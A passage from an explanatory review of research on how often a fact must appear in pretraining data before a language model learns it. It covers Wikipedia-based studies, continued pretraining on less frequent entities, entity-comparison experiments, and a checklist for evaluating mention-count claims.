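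The curve is too flat at high counts. At 10,000 mentions it predicts 59% for the GPT-2 model and 71% for the Llama model, but the models scored 83% and 85% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions. The curve's values at lower counts are therefore also approximate.

Even so, accuracy is much lower for real facts than for invented people. A model with 410 million parameters learned the attributes of 320,000 invented people with 94% accuracy from 200 exposures each, or one exposure per 160 million tokens. The curve for the Llama model gives 42% at the same relative frequency, which is 31 mentions in 5 billion tokens, and 53% at the same count of 200. The test on real facts was also easier, since the model only had to choose among answers.

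Part of the reason must be that the count includes sentences that name both the subject and the object without stating the fact. Real facts also differ in how hard they are to learn. If some need 10 mentions and others 1,000, average accuracy rises gradually even when the model learns each fact fairly suddenly. The curve can therefore be steep for uniform biographies and flat for real facts.

The two Wikipedia studies seem to disagree about when larger models do better, probably because they used different tests. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts that appear in at least 100 sequences, with little change below that. Christoph and colleagues found the benefit mainly at up to 128 mentions. Size should help most where accuracy is neither close to zero nor close to its maximum, and models reach that range after fewer mentions when they choose an answer than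 when they produce one.

### New facts about less frequent entities

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* reports that models barely learn new information about low-frequency entities during continued pretraining. The researchers chose 50 people and 50 places, half frequent in an earlier training corpus and half less frequent. They trained three models with LoRA for ten passes over 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages, then asked ten questions about each entity and scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained.

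The average scores don't support such a strong conclusion. With the best training method for OLMo 7B, the score rose from 49% to 56% for frequent entities and from 33% to 42% for less frequent ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained 11 points on frequent entities and 10 on less frequent ones after four passes. But an entity counted as acquired only when its score rose above 60%. The less frequent entities started 16 points lower in both models, so a similar improvement took fewer of them above 60%.

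The less frequent group is also far from rare. Its members, who include Rafael Nadal and Michelle Obama, each had to appear in at least 1,000 documents. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an entity has only 50 mentions.

It does show that frequency affects what a model has stored. With the right page in the prompt, OLMo scored 64% on the frequent entities and 61% on the less frequent ones, so the questions about the less frequent entities were not much harder. More training did not solve the problem. In a run of 100 passes over the entities' main pages, the small Llama model rose from 30% to a peak of 37–38% after three to five passes, then fell to 20–23%.

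### Changing frequencies in synthetic and natural text

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* provides the most direct test of whether findings from synthetic data carry over to real entities. It measures comparison instead of recall. A typical question is whether France or Brazil has the larger area. A model could recall both areas and still compare them wrongly, or choose correctly without being able to state either.

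The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters for two passes over about 1 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in synthetic sentences that state the result of a comparison, in the same wording as the test. At each checkpoint, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the language model's choice from three things: which entity had appeared more often so far, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. They then removed one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

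The first experiment varied the share of synthetic text.

| Synthetic share | How the model's choices developed |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | By frequency, then by position, with no further progress |
| 0.1% | By frequency, then by position, then increasingly by the true values from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | By frequency, then by the true values within 1,000 steps |

If a sentence takes about 20 tokens, the average country appeared in roughly 90 comparisons at a share of 0.01% and 900 at 0.1%. For this model and amount of text, the threshold for learning to compare countries lay between those two levels. At a share of 1%, the model also learned to compare pairs the researchers had left out of the synthetic sentences, so it had not just memorised the results.

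In the second experiment, the synthetic share stayed at 0.1%. The researchers made the entities about equally frequent in the natural text, in the synthetic text, in both or in neither. When frequencies in the natural text were uneven, models that compared countries went through an early phase of strongly favoring the more frequent one, whatever the synthetic sentences looked like. When frequencies were even in both kinds of text, this phase nearly disappeared and the correct method appeared earliest.

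The early preference for frequent names depended more on the synthetic sentences for people's birth years than for countries. The researchers suggest this is because natural text mentions people less often. The most frequent person had 9,598 mentions and the least frequent had none, compared with 165,998 and 26 for countries. For rarely mentioned people, a small amount of added text can evidently outweigh the natural text, so results for well-known entities may not apply to them.

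The researchers examined OLMo 2 models trained without the synthetic sentences to find out whether larger models develop in the same way. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare the areas of countries. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to do so after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. At the first checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison tasks. These include 8 of the 9 versions in which the model must choose the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually the wrong choice.

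The order of learning therefore carried over from small models trained with synthetic sentences to much larger models trained without them. This is good evidence that such experiments can reveal how models learn, but it doesn't show that an exposure count carries over. The researchers changed the data only for the small models. Balancing the natural text also changed its topics, for example by replacing texts about American politics with ones about less common countries.

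### Checking a claim about the number of mentions

For the Llama model with 360 million parameters, the curve from Christoph and colleagues reaches 50% accuracy at about 110 mentions. The table lists what to check before accepting a summary such as "a fact needs 110 mentions".

| Check | Why it matters | The figure of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models can learn rarer facts | 360 million parameters; the smaller GPT-2 model would need about 840 mentions |
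| Total tokens | The same count is a lower frequency in a larger corpus | About 5 billion, so one mention per 45 million tokens |
| Mixing ratio | Other text competes for the model's capacity | Wikipedia only, with no general web text |
| Spacing | Gains fade between exposures | One pass over shuffled text, with about 1,400 steps between mentions on average |
| Wordings | A model can memorise a repeated text without being able to answer questions about it | Natural variety, which the researchers did not count |
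| Measure | Models recognise answers before they can recall them | Choosing among complete statements |
| Guessing baseline | Lucky guesses look like learned facts | 12% accuracy with no counted mentions |

Another check is whether the count applies to single facts, because some published counts, such as those for linear relational maps, are averages over whole relations.

Correcting for guessing nearly triples the figure, to about 320 mentions. A model that knows half of the facts and guesses the rest with 12% success scores 56%, and the curve reaches 56% at that point. Some of the 12% may come from mentions that the researchers' search missed, so the correct figure could be lower. A test with open-ended answers would probably raise the figure.

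The counts of 110 and 320 mentions from the Wikipedia experiment don't apply directly to the person with 50 mentions in 10 trillion tokens. If the power law for invented people also holds for real facts, these counts correspond to about 500 and 1,500 mentions for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on that corpus. The prediction from invented people was 70. These extrapolations are rough because they span a factor of nearly 200 in model size, but all three suggest that 50 mentions are too few for such a model to answer reliably about her.
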